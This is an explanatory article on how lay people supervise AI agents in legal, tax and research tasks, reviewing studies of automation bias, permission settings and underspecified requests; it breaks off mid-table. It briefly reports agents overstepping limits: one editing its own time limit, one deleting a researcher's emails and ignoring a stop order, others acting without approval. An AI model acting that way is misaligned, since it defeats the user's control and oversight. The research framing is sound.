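# How non-experts supervise AI agents in legal, financial and scientific work

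## Supervising work that one cannot check

An AI agent is a system that plans how to reach a goal and carries out the plan over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a folder of files or a program that runs code. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent produces finished work, such as a court document ready to file, a completed tax form or a table of results. People now give agents work of this kind that they could not do themselves, and courts, tax offices and universities generally still hold the person responsible for it.

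A lay supervisor is responsible for an agent's work but lacks the expertise to do or judge that work unaided. An expert in one field can be a lay supervisor in another, such as a tax lawyer who has an agent analyse blood samples. AI safety researchers study the general problem of supervising AI systems that know or can do more than their supervisors, under the name scalable oversight. Lay people already supervise agents in practice, so the evidence includes court records and usage data as well as experiments.

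### From goal to plan to execution

Most agents have two parts. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads the user's goal and breaks it into steps. An action layer then carries them out by opening web pages, editing files, running code or logging into accounts. The results go back to the model, which may change the plan if a page fails to load or a file is in the wrong format. This cycle can repeat for many minutes. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang et al., 2026) compared 10,000 pairs of sessions in which people gave almost the same request to Perplexity's search product and to its agent. The search product worked for 33 seconds per session and the agent for 26 minutes.

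*The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh (2026) for the research institute Data & Society, describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks for and what the agent does. An error can enter when the model turns the goal into a plan, for instance by misreading what the user wants or guessing a missing fact, or when the agent carries out a sound plan badly. One of the study's examples is the AI Scientist, an automated research system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

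Passi and Singh distinguish between delegating an action and delegating discretion, which is the judgement about how to carry the action out. Someone who asks a courier to deliver a letter delegates an action, while someone who asks an agent to "answer this lawsuit" also lets it decide which defences to raise, which earlier decisions to cite and which facts to leave out. The user may never learn that there were such choices to make.

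### Three invented users

A tenant stopped paying rent after the heating failed, and the landlord has sued for eviction. The tenant cannot afford a lawyer and has a few days to respond. An AI agent is given the lease, the summons and some photographs of the boiler, and writes an answer to the suit. The answer argues that the landlord's failure to make repairs excuses the unpaid rent. It cites four court decisions and quotes from two of them.

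A sole trader who restores furniture in a home workshop gives an AI agent a year of bank statements and a folder of receipts, and the agent fills in the tax return. To do this, it decides which purchases count as business expenses and how much of the van's running costs the trader can deduct.

A biology student who has taken one course in statistics has measurements from 300 tomato plants and wants to know whether a plant's condition in its second week predicts disease in its eighth. An AI agent cleans the data, picks a statistical model, writes the code and reports that the model predicts disease with 94% accuracy.

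### Three kinds of claim

These people may still be able to check some of an agent's output, because it consists of many separate claims, some much easier to check than others. The tenant's filing is an example.

The document cites four decisions, and whether each one exists is an *open claim*, meaning one that anybody can check. The tenant can type the case's name or number into the court's website or a free database and will usually have an answer within minutes. The landlord's name and the case number on the first page are also open claims.

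That the quotation matches the decision is a *laborious claim*, one that a non-expert can settle with time or a tool. The tenant has to find the full text, find the passage and compare the wording, or use a text search to compare it. The tenant can also check the dates and sums in the filing against the lease and a year of bank statements. All this might take an evening, and it requires patience more than training.

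The claim that the decision supports the argument is an *expert claim*. Suppose the decision is real and the quotation exact, but the tenant in the earlier case had complained to the landlord in writing and set the unpaid rent aside, and this tenant did neither. The difference could be fatal to the argument or irrelevant, depending on the state's law, how later judges have read the decision, and whether a higher court has overruled it. The tenant could read the whole decision and still not know whether it supports the argument.

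Some expert claims are implicit. When an agent gives a tenant a finished answer to a lawsuit, it implies that nothing important is missing. In many courts, a defendant who leaves certain defences out of the answer may lose the right to raise them later. The tenant would not discover such an omission by looking up each sentence in the filing.

The other two cases divide up in the same way. The trader can see at a glance whether the year's largest invoice appears in the income, and can add up the receipts to test the total for expenses. Whether a new workbench is an expense to deduct this year or an asset to write off over several is a question for an accountant. The student can see whether the results cover all 300 plants and can run the code again to find out whether 94% comes out a second time. But a flawed analysis gives the same number twice, so the rerun leaves the validity of the method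 open. (Passi and Singh describe a fruit-fly laboratory where an agent reached an acceptable number by an invalid method.)

The boundaries between these kinds can move. Software that compares quotations automatically makes a laborious claim nearly as easy to check as an open one, and a legal database that flags overruled decisions lets the tenant find out some of what only a lawyer could have told them. A failed check is also stronger evidence than a passed one. If one of the four decisions turns out not to exist, the tenant has good reason to distrust the whole filing, but finding that all four exist gives little evidence that the argument holds.

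### How common this is

Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, a report from OpenAI, analysed more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from users in the United States. The users belonged to eight occupation groups, and an automated classifier matched each message to a work activity in a government database of occupations. It came out as follows:

- 61.5% of messages concerned generic work, such as writing emails, that people do in most jobs.
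- 21.8% concerned tasks of the user's own occupation.
- 16.8% concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation.

Without the generic work, the share outside the user's occupation rises to 43.5%. It was 77% among customer-experience workers and 56% among legal workers. Calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in all seven groups outside finance. With generic work back in the total, the share among people with a typical volume of messages was 18.9% in workspaces of two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than 100. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small firms may have no specialist to turn to, which would also be true of the sole trader.

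These figures count attempts at unfamiliar work. They do not show unsupervised reliance on AI, because Chin and Richmond did not observe whether anyone used the output, how good it was or whether a specialist reviewed it. Their sample does not represent the American workforce, and a message to ChatGPT need not involve an agent. The 16.8% may also be too low. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative survey and found that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities. If OpenAI's classifier has the same tendency, it understates specialised work of both sorts. They also found that adoption was "widespread but shallow", with fewer than half of workers using generative AI in most of the occupations and tasks where it appears.

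OpenAI's newer report, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), suggests that people return to such work. The figures here come from *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Among about 6,200 workers whom OpenAI followed, tasks from other occupations that the worker had already tried rose from 13.1% of AI work activity in April to 25.9% in July. This is a different measure from the 16.8%, and some of the rise is probably automatic, since the number of tasks a person has already tried can only grow. A comparison between workers gives better evidence. Those who had used AI for a given outside task in one month used it for that task again the next month 23.6% of the time, against 8.4% for similar workers who had not. OpenAI's researchers describe these people as borrowing expertise, because they explain the situation and ask for the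 result rather than for instruction in the skill. If so, repeating a task may not make them better at judging the work.

Yang and colleagues found that 59% of requests to Perplexity's agent fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% of the same people's requests to its search product. They inferred each person's occupation from what that person searched for most, which is a crude method, so the gap between the products is more reliable than either percentage. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people using OpenAI's agent Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and fastest among people who are not software developers. Over the same months, the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Even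 in June, though, fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

Workplace figures leave out people who use AI outside work, such as a tenant or a student. Google's usage data show that people also use AI for household management and education, but do not show how much of this work they would be unable to judge.

Yang and colleagues offer a more cheerful reading, on which agents let people take on tasks that are costly to produce but relatively easy to verify. For a website or a slide deck this seems right. Their model of the choice between an agent and a chatbot gives a task of $s$ steps the cost

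$$C(s) = f + m s$$

where $f$ is the fixed cost of instructing the system and reviewing the result, and $m$ is the cost of each step. An agent has a higher $f$ and a lower $m$, so it wins once a task is long enough. But $f$ does not grow with $s$, which means that reviewing a long job costs no more than reviewing a short one. That fits badly with the tenant's filing, where every further citation adds a quotation to compare and an inference to assess, and where no amount of the tenant's own time may be enough to settle the expert claims. The estimate that people with the agent finish a task in 36 minutes on average, against 269 with search alone, likewise assumes ten minutes of human oversight per task.

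Their evidence on quality has a related weakness because it depends on users noticing problems. Users showed clear dissatisfaction in their next message after 1.3% of requests to the agent and 2.9% of requests to the search product. A tenant who cannot see that a cited decision fails to support the argument will have no reason to express dissatisfaction until the hearing.

### What oversight requires

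Passi and Singh list four conditions for effective oversight. *Knowledge* means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. The tenant needs to know, for example, that language models sometimes invent court decisions. *Observation* means seeing enough of what the agent did, including the assumptions and intermediate steps behind the final document. *Control* means being able to direct and limit the agent, for example by barring it from filing anything without approval. *Intervention*, which depends on the other three, means stepping in to pause, correct, undo or shut down the work before the damage spreads.

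A user can supervise an agent before, during and after its run. Before the run, the tenant can give instructions and set limits, such as citing only decisions from the state's own courts. During the run, the tenant can follow the trace, which is the record of the agent's plan, actions and intermediate results, and halt the agent if something looks wrong. Afterwards, the tenant can check the finished document. Each stage poses a problem for a non-expert. Good instructions require some idea of what might go wrong, the trace moves fast, and a final check comes too late if the agent has already filed the document.

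The builders of the agents that Passi and Singh examined tended to prioritise intervention, and sometimes control, over knowledge and observation. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" and could interrupt at any point. Passi and Singh did their fieldwork among scientists, who could recognise a bad method once they looked closely. Lay supervisors are less able to do this, so the imbalance should hurt them more.

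People also give control to their agents. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by users of the agent OpenClaw, describes users giving it more access to their devices and accounts. One user with no coding knowledge wanted it to open programs and search the web by itself, and another was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. The debit card is a warning that giving up control may mean letting an agent spend money, although people who post about their agents are probably keener on them than most users.

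A trader can use a stop button when the problem is visible, such as when the agent opens a payment page that nobody asked for. But the button does not lower the rate of errors in expert claims if the supervisor cannot recognize them. Suppose an agent drafts 100 filings, 20 of which contain a fatal legal error, and a cautious supervisor who cannot tell good from bad stops ten. On average, two of those ten are bad, which leaves 18 bad filings among the 90 that go to court. The error rate is still 20%, the same as with no supervisor.

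The supervisor rejects 10% of wrong outputs (the detection rate) and 10% of right outputs (the false rejection rate). Rejecting more outputs in the same way would reduce the amount of work that gets through without improving its quality. Supervision improves the work that gets through only when the detection rate exceeds the false rejection rate, and for that the supervisor needs some sign that is more common in wrong outputs than in right ones.

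Many supervisors lean towards approving an agent's work, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to signs that it is wrong. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because a long run of good work makes people complacent and the rare failure harder to notice.

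## Automation bias: why wrong output is approved

Research on automation bias began in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots use the computers that monitor their aircraft. They distinguished two types of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. The tenant would make an omission error by missing the deadline printed on the summons because the agent never mentioned it. Filing an invented decision that the court's own website does not list would be a commission error.

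### The simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this work, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

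The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that students could have caught by checking the gauges or the map. They followed an average of 3.92 of these, and only one student followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They did better overall than the students without it, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events against 83.68. The aid helped on the many events it got right and did harm on the few it got wrong, so anyone who looked only at the total score would have seen an improvement and missed the harm.

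In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. It made no difference to add a second person to watch the screen, to tell students that they must verify every instruction, or to show the word "Verify" beside each one. The last result suggests that the confirmation prompts many agents use may not help much. Explaining the bias and its two types of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors, probably because nothing on the screen marks an event that the aid has missed.

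Pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of computerised cockpits through similar scenarios. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected warning signs that had never appeared. A supervisor's sincere statement that everything looked fine is therefore weak evidence that they checked.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments on automation bias with ChatGPT and 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult the chatbot or ignore it. Hidden instructions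 made it give the right answer to randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants worked without the chatbot. The others opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and incorrect advice 79.8% of the time. That gives a detection rate of 20.2% and a false rejection rate of 7.3%.

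People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was primed to be right and 31.5% when it was primed to be wrong, so bad advice led them to miss puzzles they would otherwise have solved. Access also raised their average confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which measured confidence puzzle by puzzle, participants were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. More confident answers were somewhat more likely to be correct, but confidence gave people little warning that the chatbot had misled them.

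In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, with or without help. They followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but they followed right advice less often (67.4% against 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people told right advice from wrong.

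The third experiment, with 450 people, had the most encouraging result. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). So people can do better when they have a reason to check and find out how they are doing. But the same participants received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Immediate feedback also requires somebody who already knows the answer. The tenant will get none before the hearing, and the trader may get none unless the tax office audits the return.

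Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time. This pooled figure is lower than the 79.8% from the first experiment because it includes the other two, in which some people had incentives and feedback. People rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer in the remaining 7.1%.

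### Proposed causes

The simplest explanation is that people approve wrong output because checking it takes effort. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. In their pooled data, wrong advice did less damage to people who enjoy effortful thinking and to those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, and more damage to people who said they trusted AI.

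A second cause is the authority that people attribute to the machine. Shaw and Nave suggest that people are less inclined to question an answer when it is fluent and confident. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so fluency is a poor guide to whether their output is right. Simply believing that an answer comes from a machine may also make people less likely to challenge it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error when they believed that an AI system had made it.

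Supervisors usually have other things to do. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants, most of whom played employees checking AI-written material. The paper defines *complacency* as intentionally neglecting to validate what an AI has produced. In one experiment, participants reviewed a refund request from which the AI had omitted the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Participants who felt less accountable for checking were more complacent, but this link was clear only when the refund procedure was complicated and they also had several other urgent tasks. People who hand work to an agent so they can do something else are in a similar position.

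Passi and Singh argue that a long run of good work makes people complacent. If so, high reliability makes all of this worse. When an aid is right 94% of the time, about sixteen of every seventeen checks find no error. But Skitka's students underestimated the aid's reliability and followed it anyway, so complacency may not be the full explanation. Students who said in questionnaires that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both types, which suggests that handing over responsibility was part of the reason.

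Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms produce the same behaviour. People who attribute a problem to over-reliance tend to recommend training or new procedures, which address only some of those mechanisms.

### Accountability and warnings

An obvious response to automation bias is to hold supervisors accountable. In their first experiment, Le and Kunz asked participants to check four social media posts for a clothing shop against a list of facts about the shop. Two of the posts were wrong, including one that said the shop was open 24 hours a day. Le and Kunz told some participants that they would have to justify their decisions to a manager, and told others that a basic check was enough. Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent, and complacent participants were more likely to accept the two false posts. Complacency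 made no difference to whether participants accepted the two correct posts.

This evidence that accountability helps is weaker than it may seem. Felt accountability had no significant direct effect on whether people accepted the false posts, and the effect that Le and Kunz report was entirely indirect, through complacency. Their analysis also uses how accountable people said they felt, not which instructions they received. Conscientious people may feel more accountable and check more carefully regardless of their instructions.

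Similarly, the study of pilots found that telling them they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but that pilots who had internalised a sense of accountability double-checked more and made fewer errors. A company policy that makes the employee responsible for everything the AI produces may therefore achieve little by itself.

What people are accountable for may also matter. Another of Le and Kunz's experiments used a television warranty claim in which the AI's letter attributed the fault to the customer's home power supply, although a diagnostic report indicated a possible defect in the set. More complacent participants were more prone to commission errors when they expected their employer to judge them on following the review procedure, but not when they expected to answer for the result. This suggests that asking reviewers only to confirm that they have completed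 a review is less promising than holding them accountable for the outcome.

The tenant may lose a home, and it is hard to imagine stronger accountability for the outcome. But in all of these experiments, participants had the correct information in front of them and missed errors in open claims because they did not look closely enough. Motivation should help the tenant find out whether a cited decision exists, but there is much less reason to think it would help them judge whether the decision supports the argument.

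The European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers neglects the system's design and context of use, which also cause the bias. Skitka's results at best partly support the awareness requirement, since explaining the bias reduced one type of error and left the other unchanged. Designers have also tried to reduce over-reliance by displaying uncertainty.

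### Doctors and patients

Comparable experiments are scarcer in legal and financial work than in medicine, so this section uses studies of doctors and patients in place of lawyers, accountants and their clients. The comparison is imperfect, but in medicine too, a fluent answer can contain a serious error that the reader can't easily detect.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether thorough training protects people from automation bias. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations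 for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning accuracy, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large as the averages suggest. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It does show that people with both medical expertise and AI training can fail to filter out an AI's mistakes. Lay supervisors usually lack both AI training and expertise in the field they are supervising.

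In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 lay adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. They asked participants what conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

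The chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The chatbots alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. Their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

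Automation bias explains only part of the loss. Some of it occurred because users told the chatbot too little. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the chatbot needed. Even so, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. Many users were therefore shown a correct suggestion but did not adopt it.

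The chatbots in this trial suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users then chose to list, 38.7% were correct, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Bean and colleagues collected these data in 2024, and the three chatbots are now well out of date. Newer systems ask better questions and make fewer mistakes, so less information should be lost in communication. It is less clear whether they make users better at choosing between right and wrong suggestions.

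### What an approval is worth

A little algebra shows how much a supervisor with rates like these contributes. Suppose that a share $p$ of an agent's outputs is right, and that the supervisor has a detection rate $d$ and a false rejection rate $f$. Right outputs that the supervisor approves make up $p(1-f)$ of the total, and wrong outputs that the supervisor approves make up $(1-p)(1-d)$. The error rate among approved outputs is therefore

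$$E = \frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{p(1-f) + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the rejection rates were $d = 0.202$ for wrong outputs and $f = 0.073$ for right ones. If an agent is right 90% of the time, a supervisor with these rates who reviews 100 outputs would approve 83.4 of the 90 right ones and 8.0 of the 10 wrong ones. The error rate among approved outputs would be about 8.7%, down from 10% without review. The supervisor would catch only two wrong outputs and discard about 6.6 right ones.

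The supervisor's contribution is easier to see in terms of odds:

$$\frac{E}{1-E} = \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The first fraction on the right depends only on the agent and the second only on the supervisor. Here the second is about 0.86, so an approval lowers the odds of error by about 14%. If $d = f$, as with the cautious supervisor who stopped ten filings, the second fraction equals 1 and an approval doesn't change the odds of error. To cut the error rate from 10% to 5% with the same false rejection rate, a supervisor would have to catch about 56% of wrong outputs.

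The same calculation for all three experiments by Shaw and Nave, again assuming an agent that is right 90% of the time, gives the following:

| Condition | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Error rate after approval | Right outputs discarded per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 8.7% | 6.6 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 9.4% | 17.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | 10.6% | 29.3 |
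| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 9.2% | 11.2 |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.0 |

With the 30-second limit, supervision makes the approved work slightly worse. This result could easily be noise, and some of the apparent rejections may come from people who ran out of time. The last row is probably close to the best we can expect from people without special tools, and its error rate is still almost two thirds of the original.

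These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Shaw and Nave measured the rates with an AI that was wrong about half the time. Someone whose agent is right nine times out of ten sees fewer mistakes and may well check less, which would lower the detection rate. The false rejection rate might also fall. The puzzles also differ from most delegated work because many participants could solve them unaided. Supervisors have little basis for an independent answer on expert claims, so the two rates are likely to be closer together for such claims, and approval is likely to be even weaker evidence that the output is correct.

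### When deferring is reasonable

Accepting a machine's answers without checking them can be sensible. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that this may be the best policy when the system is statistically superior, and their data support it. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, so anyone who copied every answer from a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would do far better. People with access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time still solved about 51%. Participants in the medical trial would have named many more relevant conditions if they had pasted the whole description into the chatbot and copied its reply.

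On this view, it is misleading to call every accepted error a bias. Good advice is sometimes wrong, so people who follow it will make some mistakes, but rejecting advice more often also means losing correct advice, as the last column of the table shows. The tenant has no lawyer and would probably write a worse answer alone, so filing the agent's version may be the best option available even if the tenant cannot judge it.

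Skitka's students are harder to defend in this way. Their gauges and map were always right, and a glance would have exposed each wrong instruction, although even a glance took some attention away from steering. The tenant can likewise defer to the agent on the legal argument and still spend a few minutes checking whether the four decisions exist, since that requires no legal expertise.

Reasonable deference also depends on knowing that the agent is better at the task. The tenant does not know how often it gets eviction cases right in that state, and can learn little about this from a polished document. An average can also hide how much harm particular mistakes do. Even if the agent is usually excellent, the tenant could lose their home if it omits a defence that they cannot raise later.

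Deference provides no oversight, even when it is the right choice for the user. If the tenant approves everything, a judge who assumes the tenant's signature means somebody has checked the document will be mistaken.

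## Instructions and limits set before the agent starts

Before an agent starts, its user can give it *guidance* on what to do and set *limits* on what it can do. Guidance includes the goal, the background the agent needs and perhaps a plan to agree on first. Limits cover which files, accounts and tools the agent may use, what it may spend and which acts need the user's consent. Passi and Singh treat both as parts of "steering" and call setting limits "configuration".

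Lay supervisors are much better able to set limits than to give guidance. Without knowing any law, the tenant can let the agent read a folder with copies of the lease, the summons and the photographs, but withhold access to email and the password to the court's filing system. The agent then can't file what it writes or send it to the landlord. The biology student can likewise give the agent a copy of the plant data and keep the original out of its reach. These limits restrict the harm an agent can do but don't improve its work.

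### Limits that hold

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people without a software background decide what an agent may do. The 113 participants supervised an agent that attempted 18 actions over a simulated day. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

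One group approved or refused each action as it came up. They refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions, letting about two fifths through, and only 5.9% of the required ones. Both the detection rate and the false rejection rate are far better than any in Shaw and Nave's experiments, probably because people could compare each action with the task they had been given.

Another group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that decided case by case. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and when the agent asked, they approved 133 of 199 overreaching actions. Every action that involved private information was overreach, so a "never"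 rule would have blocked only overreach, but just 10 of 35 people chose it.

The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody had real money or messages at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately after the random assignment. Limits set in advance still seem to help most when they forbid an action.

Software also has to enforce the limit. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. A prompt instruction is only guidance, even when worded as a prohibition. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete instructions, also suggests that stating constraints clearly is not enough. It estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise task completion by 15.4 percentage points, while clarifying unclear constraints would raise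 compliance by only 4.5.

Permission settings in commercial products can restrict an agent less than they appear to. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without requesting approval, even though the setting was "Needs approval". Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, offered no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. Companies change these products often, so these details may be out of date. Users can also limit an agent without relying on its settings, by withholding a password or giving it copies of files.

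### What users leave out

Guidance is harder to write. Passi and Singh describe a dilemma in which a sparse prompt leaves too much to the agent, while a full one makes the user spell out so much that delegating is no longer worthwhile. The scientists they observed could at least write the full prompt, but the tenant can't without knowing which details matter.

A request is *underspecified* when it leaves open something that affects whether the result is right. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out, using two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent. The sample consists of conversations in which the user rewrote a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. In 45% of these, the first question lacked a limit on scope, such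 as a period or place; in 37%, a technical term; and in 33%, a preference about the answer. Because the sample includes only rewritten questions, it provides little evidence of how often people leave things out.

Users may have known some of this information but not thought to mention it. In other cases, they may have learned what they wanted only by reading the answer. The tenant might ask for a document that argues for staying in the flat, see in the draft how much rent is at stake, and decide that leaving with the debt cancelled would be better. The tenant could not have included that preference in the original instructions, which is a reason to ask for a short plan or outline before the full document.

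Wen and colleagues then removed such details from test questions and gave both versions to three research agents. The answers to the incomplete questions covered less of what the full questions asked for. This was clearest when scope or technical terms were missing, which are the details newcomers to a field are least able to supply. The cited sources supported the claims about as well as they did in answers to the full questions, so a user can receive a well-sourced answer to a slightly different question and not discover the problem by checking the citations. Most often the agents gave no sign of noticing the missing details. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

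Underspecification explains only part of what goes wrong, though. For *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play different kinds of users who requested the same 74 tasks in their own words. They tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the simulated users' requests. Unstated requirements were the main cause of 17.1% of the losses overall, 22.9% for simulated older users and 6.2% for simulated experts. Simulated users are weak evidence about real people, however. In 59.9% of the losses, the agent attempted what the user asked for but got it wrong.

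### One instruction from the tenant

If the tenant uploads the documents and types only "Write my answer to this eviction suit," the agent has to settle at least the following points.

| Choice | What the agent may silently assume | Question that would expose it | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | The tenant wants to stay | Would you rather stay, or leave without owing the rent? | Tenant |
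| Complaint to the landlord | The tenant reported the fault in writing | When and how did you report the broken heating? | Tenant |
| Withheld rent | The tenant has set it aside | Do you still have the money? | Tenant |
| Sum owed | The landlord's figure is right | Have you made payments that the summons leaves out? | Tenant, with bank statements |
| Delivery of the summons | The landlord followed the rules | How and when did you receive it? | Tenant for the facts, a lawyer for their effect |
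| Defences | The lack of repairs is the only one worth raising | Which other defences should the answer include? | Lawyer |

Most of these questions require no legal knowledge, and the answers can change the legal argument. For example, the answers to the second and third would have shown that this tenant neither complained in writing nor set the rent aside, unlike the tenant in a decision the agent cited. The tenant would probably not mention how the summons arrived without being asked, because it seems to have little to do with a broken boiler.

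Adding "ask me questions first" may not help the tenant, because agents often choose their questions badly. Only 24% of the 609 questions in Li and colleagues' main experiment concerned a requirement that the user had left out. When they made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, completion on the simulated users' requests did not improve (42.1%, against 43.4% without the rule).

### Drawing out intent through small questions

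Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, developed a more systematic way to ask. They tried it on product requirements documents, which describe what a piece of software should do before anyone writes the code. It works as follows:

1. The user types a vague request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". An interviewing agent turns it into a tree of topics, with five main branches (including core functions, business rules and user experience) and smaller decisions at the ends.
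2. The agent takes one small decision at a time and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know".
3. The agent summarises the answers on that topic, adds them to a running record of the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit.
4. When no topics remain, a language model writes the document from the record.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises a more capable model and an expert grades the result. They prepared requirements documents for 37 test cases based on real websites and treated each as a hidden record of what a user wanted. The language model DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert and answered questions with access to the hidden document. Another model acted as the expert and measured the share of hidden requirements that the new document satisfied.

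The tree was compared with two baselines. In one, a coding agent (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI) wrote the document from the vague request without asking the user any questions. In the other, a model first held an ordinary open-ended conversation with the user.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Open conversation | Tree of small questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
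| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

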